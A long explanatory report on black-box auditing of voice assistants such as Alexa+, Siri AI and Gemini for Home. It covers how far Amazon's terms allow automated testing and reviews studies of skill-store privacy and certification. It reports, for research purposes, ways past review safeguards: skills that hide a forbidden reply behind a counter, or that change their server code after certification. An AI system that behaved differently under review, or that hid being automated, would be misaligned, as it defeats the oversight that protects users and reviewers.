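# Auditing closed voice assistants by black-box testing when the terms of service restrict automated use

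## How voice assistants work and why outsiders test them as black boxes

A voice assistant is a service that takes spoken requests through a speaker, phone or app and answers them or acts on them, with most of the processing done on the provider's servers. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant, which Google is now replacing with Gemini for Home. People use them to set timers, play music, switch on lights, shop and ask questions. The companies keep the code and internal data private, so academics, journalists and regulators who want to know how accurate the answers are, or where the recordings go, have to work from outside. They talk to the assistant, watch the network traffic of its devices and observe what happens to test accounts. Doing this on a useful scale requires automation, and the companies' terms of service restrict much of it.

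### From wake word to reply

Alexa is the easiest assistant to describe because Amazon documents it for outside developers, who write third-party voice apps called skills. *SkillDetective*, a study that checked skills against store policies, reports over 100,000 skills, while *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 200,000. Amazon's *Understand Custom Skills* follows the request "Alexa, get high tide for Seattle from Tide Pooler" through the system, where Tide Pooler is an example skill.

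Most of a voice assistant's processing happens in the cloud. The device waits for a wake word, and AWS's *Alexa skills* lists Alexa, Computer and Echo. Sometimes a device starts recording when nobody has said the wake word, which researchers call misactivation. Amazon's *What is the Alexa Skills Kit?* explains that after the wake word, the device streams the speech to the Alexa service in the cloud. There, speech recognition turns the audio into text, and natural language understanding identifies the user's request.

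That second stage depends on lists that the developer supplied in advance. Each skill has a set of intents, which are the actions it can perform, and each intent has a set of sample utterances, such as "when is high tide in {City}". The part in braces is a slot, which the user fills in with a detail. "Tide Pooler" is the invocation name, which identifies the skill. A request without an invocation name goes either to a built-in function, such as a timer, or to a skill of a standard type for which Amazon has fixed the wording in advance. For example, "turn on the light" reaches the skill that controls a lamp.

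For the tide request, Amazon's service packs the intent and the slot value "seattle" into a structured message and sends it over an encrypted web connection to the skill's own server. The developer may rent that server from Amazon or run it elsewhere. The server looks up the tide on a US government website and returns text, which Amazon's service converts to speech. The speaker in the kitchen then announces a high tide at about 1:42 in the morning.

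A built-in function doesn't use a developer's server. The platform (the company that runs the assistant, its servers and its skill store) produces the whole answer, which is called a first-party answer. Most skills reply in the assistant's usual voice, so a listener may not notice whether an answer came from the platform or a developer, but the source determines who is responsible for the words.

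### What this design hides

A skill's code stays on the developer's server, whereas a phone app runs on the user's handset, where a researcher can take the installed file apart. Outsiders cannot read a skill's code unless the developer publishes it, so *SkillDetective* treats conversation with the skill as the only way to learn what it does.

The same arrangement lets a skill change after Amazon has approved it. Before a skill enters the store, Amazon certifies it by checking it against rules on policy, security and quality. According to Amazon's *Submit Alexa Skills for Certification*, the developer cannot alter a live skill's configuration, and any revision goes into a new development version. But the configuration covers only the part that Amazon hosts. An engineering post, codecentric's *Non-Breaking Lambda Deployments for Alexa Skills using Versions and Aliases* (2018), explains that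 a change to the skill's language model may wait several days for certification, while the developer can replace the server code behind the live skill immediately. A skill that told jokes during the review could ask for a telephone number a week later without any change to the part that Amazon locked. A test by Amazon or anyone else therefore shows only how the skill behaved on the day of the test.

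Network traffic gives only a partial view. The call to Tide Pooler's server starts in Amazon's cloud, so a router in the user's home records only a connection to Amazon. Some skills supply audio files from websites the developer chooses, and a device that fetches such a file contacts another company directly. Even then, encryption hides the content. Iqbal and colleagues could see which endpoints (servers) an Echo speaker contacted, but they could not read what it sent or follow the data after it arrived.

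It is also hard to establish from outside what Amazon sends to the skill. In 2023 Iqbal and colleagues reported that skills received keywords from a request but never the raw audio. Under the *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), Amazon may now also share text transcripts of requests with third-party services.

Developers have some of the same difficulties with their own products. *VORI* (Alrumayh and Tan, 2022), a study of how flexibly skills understand their users, describes the platform as a black box even to developers. When something goes wrong, Alexa typically gives a stock apology and quits. The cause might be background noise, an unexpected phrasing, the speaker's accent or a network failure. A developer who adds a handler for requests that match no intent can learn that such a request arrived, but not what the user said. An outside tester who hears the apology has even less information.

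### Black-box testing and its targets

Black-box testing means judging a system only from its inputs and outputs, without access to its code or internal data. Depending on the research question, the relevant outputs of a voice assistant may include its speech, its network connections, messages in its app and the advertisements that later reach the account holder.

Much of the work concerns third-party skills. A typical question is whether a skill for children asks for personal information, which store policy forbids. A violation counts against both the developer and the certification process that let the skill through.

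Researchers need other methods to study the platform's own data practices, because an assistant's spoken replies don't show how the company uses what it records. Iqbal and colleagues gave test accounts different histories of skill use and looked for differences in the advertising each account received. This evidence is indirect. It can show that the information had an effect somewhere, but researchers have to infer the route it took.

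The remaining target is the assistant's own answers, which can be tested for accuracy and for whether they treat different subjects or speakers alike. Researchers need to separate these answers from those supplied by skills. Otherwise they can't tell whether a skill or Alexa itself is responsible for, say, a false statement about a medicine. Separating them has become harder. Under the 2026 terms, Alexa may pass a request to third-party services to obtain information, including material from the web, so a user who never named a skill may still hear an answer that depends on another company.

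### Three ways in

The most complete of the three methods is to play spoken commands to a physical device through a loudspeaker. Iqbal and colleagues used text-to-speech software to turn written commands into audio, which a program then played to ordinary Echo speakers. If a reply ran longer than 30 seconds, or Alexa waited for a further answer, the program played "Alexa, stop" and went on to the next command. This method tests everything a customer uses, from the microphone onwards, and is the only one that produces real device traffic. It is also slow, because each exchange happens at speaking speed, and a noisy room can spoil a result.

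Testers can also view the account through its companion app. Amazon's app runs on phones, tablets and desktop browsers. It describes every published skill and can display cards with a written version of what a skill said, so the tester doesn't have to transcribe audio. Users also grant permissions there, for example when a skill requests personal information. Until recently the app mainly supplemented the speaker, but Amazon's *Alexa+ at your fingertips* now invites users to type or talk to the assistant in the app or a browser, so testers can question the assistant directly there.

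The third route is the simulator, a developer web page with a virtual device that takes typed input and replies in text. Amazon built it so that developers could test their skills without buying a speaker, and anyone with a developer account can use it. Researchers value it because the virtual device can also reach other people's skills in the store. *SkillDetective* controlled it with Selenium, a tool that automates a web browser, and so could hold many more conversations than a loudspeaker would allow.

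Testing with typed text in a simulator is fast, but it leaves some behavior untested. As Alrumayh and Tan point out, typed text cannot test accents or pronunciation, and the simulator does not support some functions, such as alarms. The simulator also does not transcribe recordings that a skill plays from an outside server, so *SkillDetective* had to process those files separately. Because no physical speaker is involved, simulator tests cannot show whether a speaker activates by mistake or what a device in someone's home transmits.

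### The products in late 2026

Most published research tested assistants that matched requests to prepared functions. All three companies have since moved to large language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and compose each reply as they go.

Amazon (2025) introduced its version, Alexa+, in February 2025, and TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) dates the full American release to 4 February 2026. A Canadian release followed. In the United States, Alexa+ costs $19.99 a month or comes with Prime membership, and non-members can use a free version for chat in the browser and app (Amazon, 2026). EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust*, citing the magazine PCMag, describes Prime members who hadn't asked for Alexa+ but whose speakers switched to it after a brief notice.

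Google launched Gemini for Home in October 2025 and still labelled it "early access" in its Google Home change log in May 2026. It is optional for now. Schenck (2026) reports in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays* that Google will retire the old Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027.

Apple's replacement, Siri AI, launched with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, as a beta and at first only in English. According to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026), Apple used Google's Gemini models in training it. Apple (2026) limited Siri AI to recent hardware (on phones, the iPhone 15 Pro and later). The company also announced that it would not at first offer the assistant on iPhones in the European Union or on any device in China.

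The old and new assistants therefore coexist under the same brand names, sometimes on identical speakers. Researchers have to record which assistant answered, on what device and in which country, because the name "Alexa" alone no longer identifies what they tested.

Siri AI also differs from the architecture described above. Some of its models run on the device, and others run on servers in Apple's Private Cloud Compute system. A request handled entirely on the phone may produce no network traffic for a researcher to capture. Apple promises that the servers neither store personal data nor expose it to anyone, including Apple, and that outside experts can verify this. That verification covers privacy and does not let anyone examine how Siri arrives at its answers.

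Google and Amazon both had stores for third-party voice apps, but Google closed its version, conversational actions, in June 2023, so nobody can repeat studies of them. Amazon still supports its version, skills. Its developer pages explain how to build them, and the 2026 terms cover them. But Amazon now focuses more on connecting Alexa+ directly to large partners such as Uber Eats, OpenTable and Spotify. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) also describes new tools that let makers of smart home products build in deeper features. Anyone repeating an older skill study on Alexa+ should first check that the old invocation phrases still reach the same skills.

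### What generated replies change for a tester

The older tools relied on the same input leading to the same output. *SkillDetective* mapped each skill as a tree, with the skill's replies as nodes and the tester's answers as branches, and restarted the conversation to explore each branch. Alrumayh and Tan sorted replies by stock phrases, counting "sorry, I don't understand" as a failure and "created successfully" as a success. A language model may word its answer differently each time, and may be right one day and wrong the next. Phrase lists then miss too much, and a person or another program has to judge what each reply means.

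Asking a question once also proves little. If an assistant answers a question wrongly with probability *p*, independently each time, the chance of seeing the error at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the error occurs one time in twenty, a single attempt will miss it 95 per cent of the time, and a tester needs 59 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Testing a hundred questions this way takes 5,900 exchanges. Automation is therefore close to necessary for measuring how often generated answers are wrong, whereas it was only a convenience for testing skills with fixed scripts.

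Answers to test questions may not be independent. Alexa+ carries context from one device to another, and Siri AI can draw on a user's messages, emails and photos, so an earlier question or an old email may affect the next answer. Testers can reduce this problem by using new accounts and controlling the history of each, but they then have more accounts to create and maintain.

The product also changes during a study. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026), published on 25 November 2026, describes Google's second update that month, which fixed faults in follow-up commands, among other changes. Tests run throughout November would have measured more than one version of the assistant, so a difference between results from the first and last weeks might come from the update or from chance.

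To find out what a voice assistant tells its users, a researcher has to question the consumer product. Alexa+ runs on Amazon's own Nova models and on models from Anthropic, according to Neowin's *Amazon takes on ChatGPT as Alexa+ rolls out to all U.S. users*. A customer's request also passes through speech recognition, the account's stored context and whatever outside services Amazon consults, and any of these can alter the answer. Testing the underlying language model through an API, a programming interface that lets developers query a model directly, therefore provides evidence about only one component.

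## What the terms of service say about automated use

Amazon's terms for Alexa customers do not ban automated testing outright, but several clauses come close. Amazon plainly does not allow researchers to copy the skill store with a program or use the developer simulator to test other people's skills. It is unclear whether they may play synthetic speech to an Echo speaker. Logging the speaker's connections at one's own router breaks no specific rule. The broadest restriction limits customers to personal use of Alexa, whether or not the use is automated, so even a researcher who asks questions by hand may be violating the terms.

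Separate contracts with Google and Apple cover Gemini for Home and Siri, so testers of those products can't assume these contracts have the same gaps as Amazon's. A contract's wording also doesn't settle whether a court would enforce it.

### The documents behind one speaker

The owner of an Echo accepts at least five documents. The Device Terms of Use (Amazon, 2024) cover the hardware and its software. The Alexa Terms of Use cover the assistant and define "Alexa" to include third-party skills and the companion app, so they also apply to a conversation with another company's skill. Both agreements incorporate the Privacy Notice, an Acceptable Use Policy and the Conditions of Use, which are Amazon's general contract for its website, products and services. Using the product counts as acceptance, and the account holder also accepts on behalf of everyone else who uses the account, which in a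 laboratory would include the research assistants.

These documents differ in strictness, so their order of precedence matters. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) exclude robots, but give way to the terms for a particular service wherever the two are inconsistent. The Alexa Terms don't mention automation. The better reading is that both documents apply, because the Alexa Terms expressly incorporate the Conditions and omitting automation doesn't make them inconsistent with the exclusion, though a researcher might argue that the Alexa Terms displace it.

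Amazon dated that version of the Conditions 30 May 2025 and has revised it since. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record kept by a service that tracks platform contracts, shows that the rules on software agents were unchanged on 11 August 2026. A new version took effect three days later. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026) counts 35 sentences added, 7 removed and 13 modified, but its summary describes only a move from courts to private arbitration. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) quotes the agent rules from the August version, notes that they were not among the changes Amazon announced, and reports that the ban on robots remains. The 2025 wording on agents and robots, which matters most to testers, therefore appears to be current.

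The August revision also shows how quickly the rules can change during a study. *Amazon reinstates binding arbitration, bars class-action lawsuits* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that Amazon emailed customers on the day the changes took effect and treated continued use as agreement. A test that ran from July to September took place under two contracts. Researchers who may later have to show which rules applied should save a dated copy of each document.

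### Personal use and the exclusion of robots

The Alexa Terms limit customers to "personal and non-commercial use". A university experiment is usually non-commercial, but less clearly personal. If "personal" means for private household purposes, the phrase excludes research done for an employer. If the whole phrase is meant to stop people from exploiting the service as a business, for example by reselling it, it doesn't exclude an academic who publishes findings. It is harder to argue that a consumer magazine's use is allowed, because the magazine sells what it publishes, and harder still for a paid auditing firm. This uncertainty is about the purpose of the questions, so it is the same whether a person or a program asks them.

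The Conditions grant a similar license for all of Amazon's services. Its exclusions include "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools" and any collection and use of product listings, descriptions or prices. The British counterpart, *Conditions of Use & Sale*, has the same exclusion of robots.

A program that downloads the page of every skill in the store is a robot in the ordinary sense of a web crawler, and it collects listings and descriptions. The clause on listings isn't limited to automated collection and, read literally, covers a student who copies skill descriptions into a spreadsheet by hand.

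### Amazon's rules for software agents

The Conditions also contain a section on Agents, which Amazon defines broadly as programs or online services that act for a person or organization with full or partial autonomy. The rules apply to anyone who uses an Agent with an Amazon service, or who allows or causes that use.

An Agent must identify itself at all times. Every web request it sends must include "Agent/" followed by its name in the user agent string, a line of text that tells a website which program is making the request. The Agent may not conceal what it is, for example by imitating the speed of human typing or by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from computers. If a question or prompt is meant to determine whether a human or a computer is present, it must answer truthfully. It may not get around measures that block or limit agents, and it must stay away once Amazon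 has asked it to.

Under these rules, Amazon accepts some automation if the software identifies itself. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion of robots, because a crawler could identify itself in every request and follow the agent rules, yet still gather data in a way that the license excludes. There is little outside guidance on this conflict, since ConductAtlas lists no equivalent of the agent clause among the 352 platforms it compares.

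### Is a loudspeaker script a robot or an agent?

The loudspeaker setup that Iqbal and colleagues used is arguably a robot, because it is a machine that uses an Amazon service for hours at a time to collect data. The Conditions cover Amazon's products as well as its website, so they apply to the Echo. The argument against this is that "robots" appears between data mining and similar "extraction tools", which suggests programs that pull records out of a website. A loudspeaker only makes a sound in a room, and the Echo then sends Amazon what it would have sent if a person had spoken.

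Whether the narrow reading applies may depend on what else the program does. A program that also records and transcribes thousands of replies is gathering data by any ordinary meaning of the phrase. The case for the narrow reading is much stronger if the program only gives an account a history of use and the researchers take their measurements from advertisements on other websites.

Whether the script is an Agent depends on how autonomously it operates. A program that plays a fixed list of commands at fixed intervals does so regardless of the assistant's replies. Iqbal and colleagues' script was slightly more autonomous because it cut off long replies. *SkillDetective* chose each answer based on what the skill had just said, and a language model could generate everything a simulated customer says. The last two are at least semi-autonomous, and only the fixed list has a strong claim to fall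 outside the definition.

If the script is an Agent, it is hard to see how it could comply with the naming rule. The Echo sends the web requests, not the script, and researchers can't add a name to them without tampering with the Echo's software, which Amazon also forbids. So either the rule doesn't apply to speech, or no loudspeaker test can satisfy it.

The ban on concealment raises a similar problem. Its examples of forbidden imitation end with the general phrase "other interactions", which could cover a synthetic voice because it imitates a person. But a device that takes spoken commands offers no obvious alternative to a synthetic voice, and using the device's normal input method is not the same as hiding. A researcher could have the script announce at the start of each session that an automated test is speaking. That would be evidence of good faith, although the contract makes no provision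 for it, and the announcement might change the assistant's answers if the system retains it.

The narrow reading seems more natural for smart speakers, because the technical rules all concern web requests, keystrokes, page navigation and CAPTCHAs. It is much weaker for a script that types to Alexa+ in a browser, where every one of those rules can apply. Even an auditor with a good argument may lose the account, because Amazon reserves the right to end anyone's access to Alexa at its discretion and without notice.

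None of this shows whether earlier studies broke the rules. Iqbal and colleagues published in 2023, and a contract dated 2025 or 2026 doesn't show what terms they had agreed to.

### Safeguards, test accounts and network traffic

The Acceptable Use Policy, which Amazon (2026) last updated on 1 January, doesn't mention automation, but it forbids customers to circumvent "measures designed to ensure the safety, security, or intended functionality" of the service. Asking Alexa whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy doesn't circumvent any such measure, but repeatedly rewording a refused request until Alexa answers it arguably does. Rewording requests this way is a common way to test a safeguard, but the policy has no exception for safety research.

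Customers also may not use Alexa to "intentionally deceive, mislead, or spread misinformation". This could affect experiments with personas, which are test accounts that researchers give controlled histories and compare with a control account. Researchers who have a persona ask only about cars are intentionally misleading Amazon's advertising systems. Still, the clause lists deception alongside misinformation, which suggests that Amazon was thinking of people being deceived.

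The 2025 Conditions do not limit how many accounts one person may open. Amazon's ban on false email addresses appears in a section about reviews and other content that customers post. A researcher who opens ten accounts with working addresses and valid payment cards therefore breaks no explicit rule, although the license covers only personal use.

The software terms in the same document forbid reverse engineering, tampering, bypassing security, and any procedure for deriving the source code "or other underlying components", which Amazon says include model weights (the learned numbers that make up a language model). Black-box testing with ordinary questions does not breach this clause, because it shows how an assistant behaves without revealing its weights, but sending queries designed to reconstruct the model would breach it.

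Neither the Device Terms nor the Alexa Terms has a clause against observing one's own network. A router can log which endpoints an Echo contacts without interfering with the device or its software. Decrypting what the Echo sends could breach the terms, because it would probably require bypassing the software's security. The device's open-source software is open to inspection, because only its open-source license applies to it.

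Another clause could affect what researchers do with Alexa+ replies after testing. It bars customers from using AI-generated content from Amazon's services, directly or indirectly, to develop or improve machine learning models, and from allowing anyone else to do so. Amazon presumably wrote this with competitors in mind, but a team that trains a small classifier to sort Alexa+ replies into right and wrong is also using Amazon's output to develop a machine learning model. If the team publishes its transcripts, other people may train models on them, and Amazon could say that the team allowed it. Scoring replies by hand avoids the first problem, and releasing the transcripts only to researchers who agree not to train models on them would reduce the second.

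### The developer agreements behind the simulator

A researcher who opens the simulator does so as a developer and accepts another set of contracts. Amazon's developer portal terms (2020) allow use only in connection with the developer program and rule out "any other commercial or non-commercial purposes". An academic therefore can't defend the work as non-commercial, as they could under the consumer terms.

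Amazon's *Program Materials License Agreement* (2020) is just as narrow. Developers may use Amazon's tools to develop, test and promote their own products, through the interfaces Amazon designates and within its usage limits. A developer therefore has a good case for automating tests of their own skill, as long as the scripts don't overburden the portal. Testing other people's skills, whether by hand or by script, is outside the stated purpose. A researcher who also builds skills could argue that studying competitors is part of development. That argument might cover a handful of conversations, but hardly a survey of several thousand skills.

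The consumer rules on robots and agents may not apply to the simulator. Under the portal terms, the entire agreement about use of the portal consists of those terms, the developer agreement and any nondisclosure agreement. But the virtual device still gives access to Alexa, and the Alexa Terms apply to anyone who uses Alexa. Scripted research on the simulator conflicts with the limits on what the simulator may be used for, even if the consumer rules on automation don't apply.

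The main developer agreement, which Amazon (2026) updated on 1 April, covers more than the simulator. It bars developers from accessing or using anyone's services, including those of third parties, "in any unauthorized manner". Every test message to a skill reaches a server that the skill's developer rents or owns, so the developer, as well as Amazon, might have a complaint. Developers must also make sure that everything they submit follows store policy. A researcher who submits a rule-breaking skill to see whether certification catches it therefore deliberately breaches the agreement.

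The same agreement requires written permission for "press releases or other publicity" about Amazon or its developer program. A scientific paper is not publicity in the usual sense, but a university's press release about the paper is harder to defend. If Amazon finds a breach, it can suspend the developer account immediately.

Some researchers might prefer to build their own Alexa client, since a program on their own computer could log messages before encrypting them. Amazon's *Alexa Voice Service Program Requirements* almost entirely rule this out, because they forbid builders to store audio, transcripts or metadata, send traffic through a proxy, or use the service to monitor the performance or functionality of Amazon's products. The ban on monitoring is the closest Amazon comes to forbidding audits in general, but it applies only to people who build Alexa into products.

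### How ChatGPT and Claude differ

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots ChatGPT and Claude have voice modes, address automation more directly. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit access "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", except with an API key or explicit permission. A script that plays synthetic speech to Claude's voice mode is clearly an automated means, so there is little doubt about the question that Amazon leaves open. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic consumer terms* (2026) shows that the document was still dated 8 October 2025 when the page was captured on 21 October 2026.

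OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* prohibit "automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output". This clause concerns the collection of answers, whereas Anthropic's concerns access. If a program plays the questions and a person writes down ChatGPT's replies, the tester has some room to argue that nothing was extracted automatically. That argument no longer holds if software records and transcribes the replies. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also matter because they prevail over the terms of use in any conflict.

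Both companies direct automated work to their APIs. OpenAI's *Business terms* explicitly forbid business customers to extract data except by methods the APIs permit. Researchers can therefore query the underlying models at scale with permission.

### Methods against clauses

The table applies Amazon's wording to the main research methods. It assumes that researchers capture network traffic without breaking its encryption, ask questions manually without trying to defeat a safeguard, and use simulator scripts to test other people's skills.

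| Method | Personal use only | Robots and data mining | Agent rules | Tampering, circumvention and deception | Developer agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping the skill store | Arguable | Clearly barred | Clearly barred unless the program identifies itself | Untouched unless it evades a block | Untouched |
| Scripts in the simulator | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Untouched | Clearly barred |
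| Scripted speech through a loudspeaker | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Untouched | Untouched |
| Passive capture of one's own traffic | Arguable | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Several test accounts | Arguable | Untouched | Untouched | Arguable | Untouched |
| Questions asked by hand | Arguable | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

Studies often combine several rows. An experiment on advertising might use ten accounts, a loudspeaker script for each and a crawler to record the advertisements, and the doubts about each part would apply to the whole experiment. Replacing the script with paid students would remove the questions about robots and agents, but not the one about personal use.

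### Why platforms restrict automation

Amazon gives few reasons for the restrictions in these contracts, so most have to be inferred from the wording. One reason is explicit in the portal terms, which forbid developers to overburden the system or interfere with other people's use of it. This is a fair concern about scripts that open many simulator sessions at once, but it hardly applies to a loudspeaker playing questions to one Echo, which can't receive them faster than someone can speak. At 20 seconds each, the 5,900 exchanges needed to test a hundred questions thoroughly would take about 33 hours.

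Fraud is a more serious worry. Under the Alexa Terms, voice purchasing is on by default and uses the account's stored payment method, so software that speaks to the assistant can place orders. Amazon has good reason to check whether a person approved an order, and the duty to answer truthfully about being a computer helps it do so. Researchers can turn voice purchasing off. Personas are a subtler problem, because advertisers may pay to reach a customer who doesn't exist.

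Several rules protect other people's privacy. The Conditions do not permit copying account information for a third party's benefit, and the ban on storing audio in home-built clients protects anyone who speaks to one. An audit that uses only synthetic voices and the researchers' own accounts poses little risk to other people's privacy, as long as nobody else talks near the microphone.

The companies also want to prevent others from copying their models. Amazon states this explicitly in its clauses on AI-generated content and model weights. A large audit can look to the platform like an attempt to collect training data, since both involve asking thousands of varied questions and recording every answer. They differ in how the answers are used afterwards, which the platform can't see.

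PPC Land, a trade publication, offers a commercial explanation for the agent rules. Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and a shopping agent that compares prices and places an order without displaying sponsored products takes away views that advertisers pay for. PPC Land also connects the rules to Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping assistant. This interpretation would explain why the technical requirements concern browsers and web pages. If that interpretation is right, Amazon has no comparable reason to object to a loudspeaker test, because the test doesn't skip anything Alexa plays.

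## Evidence from skill stores: listings, published code and test submissions

Amazon's review of new skills was lax when researchers tested it in 2019 and 2020. One team submitted 234 skills that deliberately broke store policy, and Amazon eventually approved them all. Another team found that about two in five published skills that requested personal data had privacy policies that didn't properly explain the request. These findings show that harmful skills could reach the store, but not how often they did or whether they harmed anyone.

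The evidence comes from the store's web pages, code that developers posted online and test submissions to the companies' reviewers, and little of it required talking to Alexa.

### Permissions and privacy policies

Each skill has a public store page showing its description, developer, ratings and permissions. If the user agrees, a permission lets the skill take an item of personal data, such as an email address, from the user's Amazon account. Amazon requires skills that collect personal information to have a privacy policy, which is linked from the page. If a skill requests the user's address but its policy doesn't mention addresses, anyone can notice the omission without opening the skill.

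*SkillVet* (Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues, 2021) looked for such gaps. In July 2020 the researchers used a crawler, of the kind that Amazon's terms bar, to copy 199,295 listings from 11 national stores. Because many skills appear in several countries, the listings covered 112,029 separate skills, of which only 2,608 requested any permission. The researchers then labelled the policies of 1,758 permission-requesting skills from the five English-language stores.

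They called a policy complete if it accounted for every permission. Aircraft Radar, for example, requests the device's address, and its policy states that it uses the address to search for nearby aircraft. A policy was partial if it covered only some of the permissions or mentioned nothing more specific than "personally identifiable information". It was broken if it covered none of them, its link was dead or there was no policy. Of the skills, 57 per cent had complete policies, 18 per cent partial and 25 per cent broken. The study's headline figure of 43 per cent combines partial and broken policies and applies to those 1,758 skills, which are under 2 per cent of the skills collected.

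*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,124 skills from the US store and found that a lower share, 23 per cent, had policies that didn't fully disclose the data the skills requested. The figure is probably lower because Lentzsch and colleagues accepted vague wording as disclosure. Whether to count another 18 per cent as failing depends on how much detail a policy should give.

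Much of this looks like carelessness, since Lentzsch and colleagues traced faults in 46 skills to two policy templates. It is harder to excuse the 16 skills that requested an address or postal code while their policies contained potentially deceptive statements, such as a promise never to collect personal data.

Reading policies by hand is slow, so Edu and colleagues built SkillVet to automate it. The program splits a policy into sentences and discards those that only give contact details or contain a negation such as "does not". Eight classifiers, trained on more than 10,000 labelled sentences, each detect one kind of data, and a ninth identifies sentences that concern none of them. SkillVet then compares the data mentioned in the policy with the permissions on the store page. On 972 new policies, it matched the human label 93 per cent of the time, but only 82 per cent for partial policies.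 The negation rule caused some of the errors. For example, SkillVet discards a promise not to share an address with other companies, even though the promise implies that the skill collects the address.

Even a perfect reading of the listing would not show exactly what data a skill collects. A skill may request a permission and never use it, or collect data without one by asking aloud. It can also have the user link an outside account through a website where the developer can ask for anything. In the full collection, 5,230 skills used account linking, twice as many as requested permissions. When Edu and colleagues linked accounts for 70 of them by hand, 65 asked for personal data outside Amazon's permission system. One of these, a revision aid for school science exams, requested the user's name and email through Amazon and then asked for a home address during linking.

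### What happened after researchers reported the problems

Edu, Ferrer-Aran and colleagues repeated their earlier crawl to see whether the store had improved. *Measuring Alexa Skill Privacy Practices across Three Years* (2022) compares listings from May 2019, July 2020 and April 2021. The share of permission-requesting skills with partial or broken policies rose from 47 per cent to 51 per cent, then fell to 36 per cent.

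The follow-up's figure of 51 per cent and the earlier study's 43 per cent are for the same month. The follow-up relied on a trained model where the earlier study used human labels, and some links may have stopped working before the team checked them. The follow-up's trend is more reliable than any single percentage because it used the same method for all three years.

From August 2020, the researchers reported 675 faulty skills to Amazon, and to the developers where they had contact details. Of these skills, 246 had broken policies. Almost a year later, 107 of the 246 still had broken policies, 29 had partial policies, 41 had complete policies, 24 no longer requested the data and 45 were no longer in the store.

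It is unclear whether the reports led to the repairs, because the study had no comparison group of skills that the team deliberately left unreported. Of all 659 skills with broken policies in July 2020, 48 per cent still had broken policies the following April. The figure for the reported skills was close, at 43.5 per cent, so many of the repairs might have happened anyway. Policies can also break without any decision by the developer. Eighty skills went from having complete policies to broken ones between 2019 and 2020 when their policy pages disappeared, perhaps because nobody maintained the skills any more.

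### Published source code

A skill's source code can show what the skill does with the data, which its listing can't. For *SkillScanner* (2023), Liao, Cheng and colleagues collected 2,451 Alexa skills whose developers had posted the code on GitHub. Reading public code doesn't involve using Alexa, so this part of the study largely falls outside Amazon's terms.

SkillScanner examines a skill's code without running it. It searches for questions such as "What is your name?" and checks whether the skill has a slot that can capture the answer. It then follows the answer through the code to see whether the skill repeats it to the user, stores it in a database or ignores it. The result can be compared with the skill's stated permissions and privacy policy. SkillScanner also checks everything the skill might say for forbidden content, such as requests for a five-star rating. Because it reads every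 branch of the code, it can find questions that a conversational tester such as SkillDetective might never trigger.

The program found 1,328 violations in 786 skills, about a third of the collection. Of the violations, 694 concerned privacy. Others were trivial, such as capital letters in an invocation name, so the total is a poor measure of how dangerous the skills are.

The study is more useful for explaining where violations come from. Developers introduced 32 per cent of them by copying code. Liao and colleagues found violations in 42 sample skills from what appear to be Amazon's own Alexa accounts on GitHub, and copying from those samples produced 81 violations in other skills. A survey of 34 developers also suggests that many don't know the rules. All but one said they were at least somewhat aware of Amazon's policies, but when shown example skills, only 13 recognized that asking for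 a five-star rating breaks the rules, and only one objected to a skill that predicted a baby's gender.

These 2,451 skills are probably not typical of the store. Companies that earn money from a skill have reason to keep its code private, while students and hobbyists often post theirs. Of the collected skills, 85 had the invocation name "hello world", the traditional name for a beginner's first program. Some of the code may never have reached the store, and developers may have changed the version on the server since posting the code. SkillScanner can also flag a sentence that the finished skill never speaks. The finding that a third of these skills had violations therefore doesn't show how common violations are among the skills people use.

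### Submitting skills that break the rules

Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, tested how Amazon and Google review third-party voice apps. Between April 2019 and July 2020 they submitted 234 Alexa skills and 381 Google actions, each of which broke one of 55 policies. Many of the skills gave a single fact and ended, and others told a story but asked for personal information in the opening line. The researchers kept them simple so that a reviewer could easily find the violation.

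| Type of app | Submitted | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the 234 skills at the first attempt. To the 41 it rejected, the researchers added a counter that withheld the forbidden reply until, for example, the sixth time someone opened the skill. Amazon then approved 38 on the second submission and the other three after further attempts. The first-attempt rate of 82 per cent is a better guide to how the review treated a careless developer than the final 100 per cent, which shows what a persistent developer could achieve. Google still refused 233 actions after the team tried the same method.

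Amazon twice rejected a skill containing hate speech, giving a different reason each time, and then approved it with the same content. A single account submitted 20 skills within ten minutes, each breaking a different policy, and Amazon approved all 20 on a single day. The database of a children's skill that asked for names showed that the tester, whether a person or a program, had entered full names. The violation had therefore come up during the review, but Amazon still approved the skill.

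The comparison with Google is less reliable because Google's better result came partly from noticing the experiment. The researchers put a spoken warning before the most offensive content to protect reviewers and users, and Google rejected some actions because they appeared to be tests. The 615 submissions also included many general skills that the team resubmitted in the children's category, so there were fewer than 615 separate designs.

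Cheng and colleagues also typed questions by hand to 755 published Alexa skills for children, choosing skills with a privacy policy or a low rating because these seemed more likely to break the rules. They found violations in 31, or 4 per cent, and in one of the 114 Google actions for children. Most of the 31 asked for details such as a child's name or contained advertising. Short conversations would miss a reply that a developer had used a counter to delay, but the low number suggests that few developers were exploiting the weak review process.

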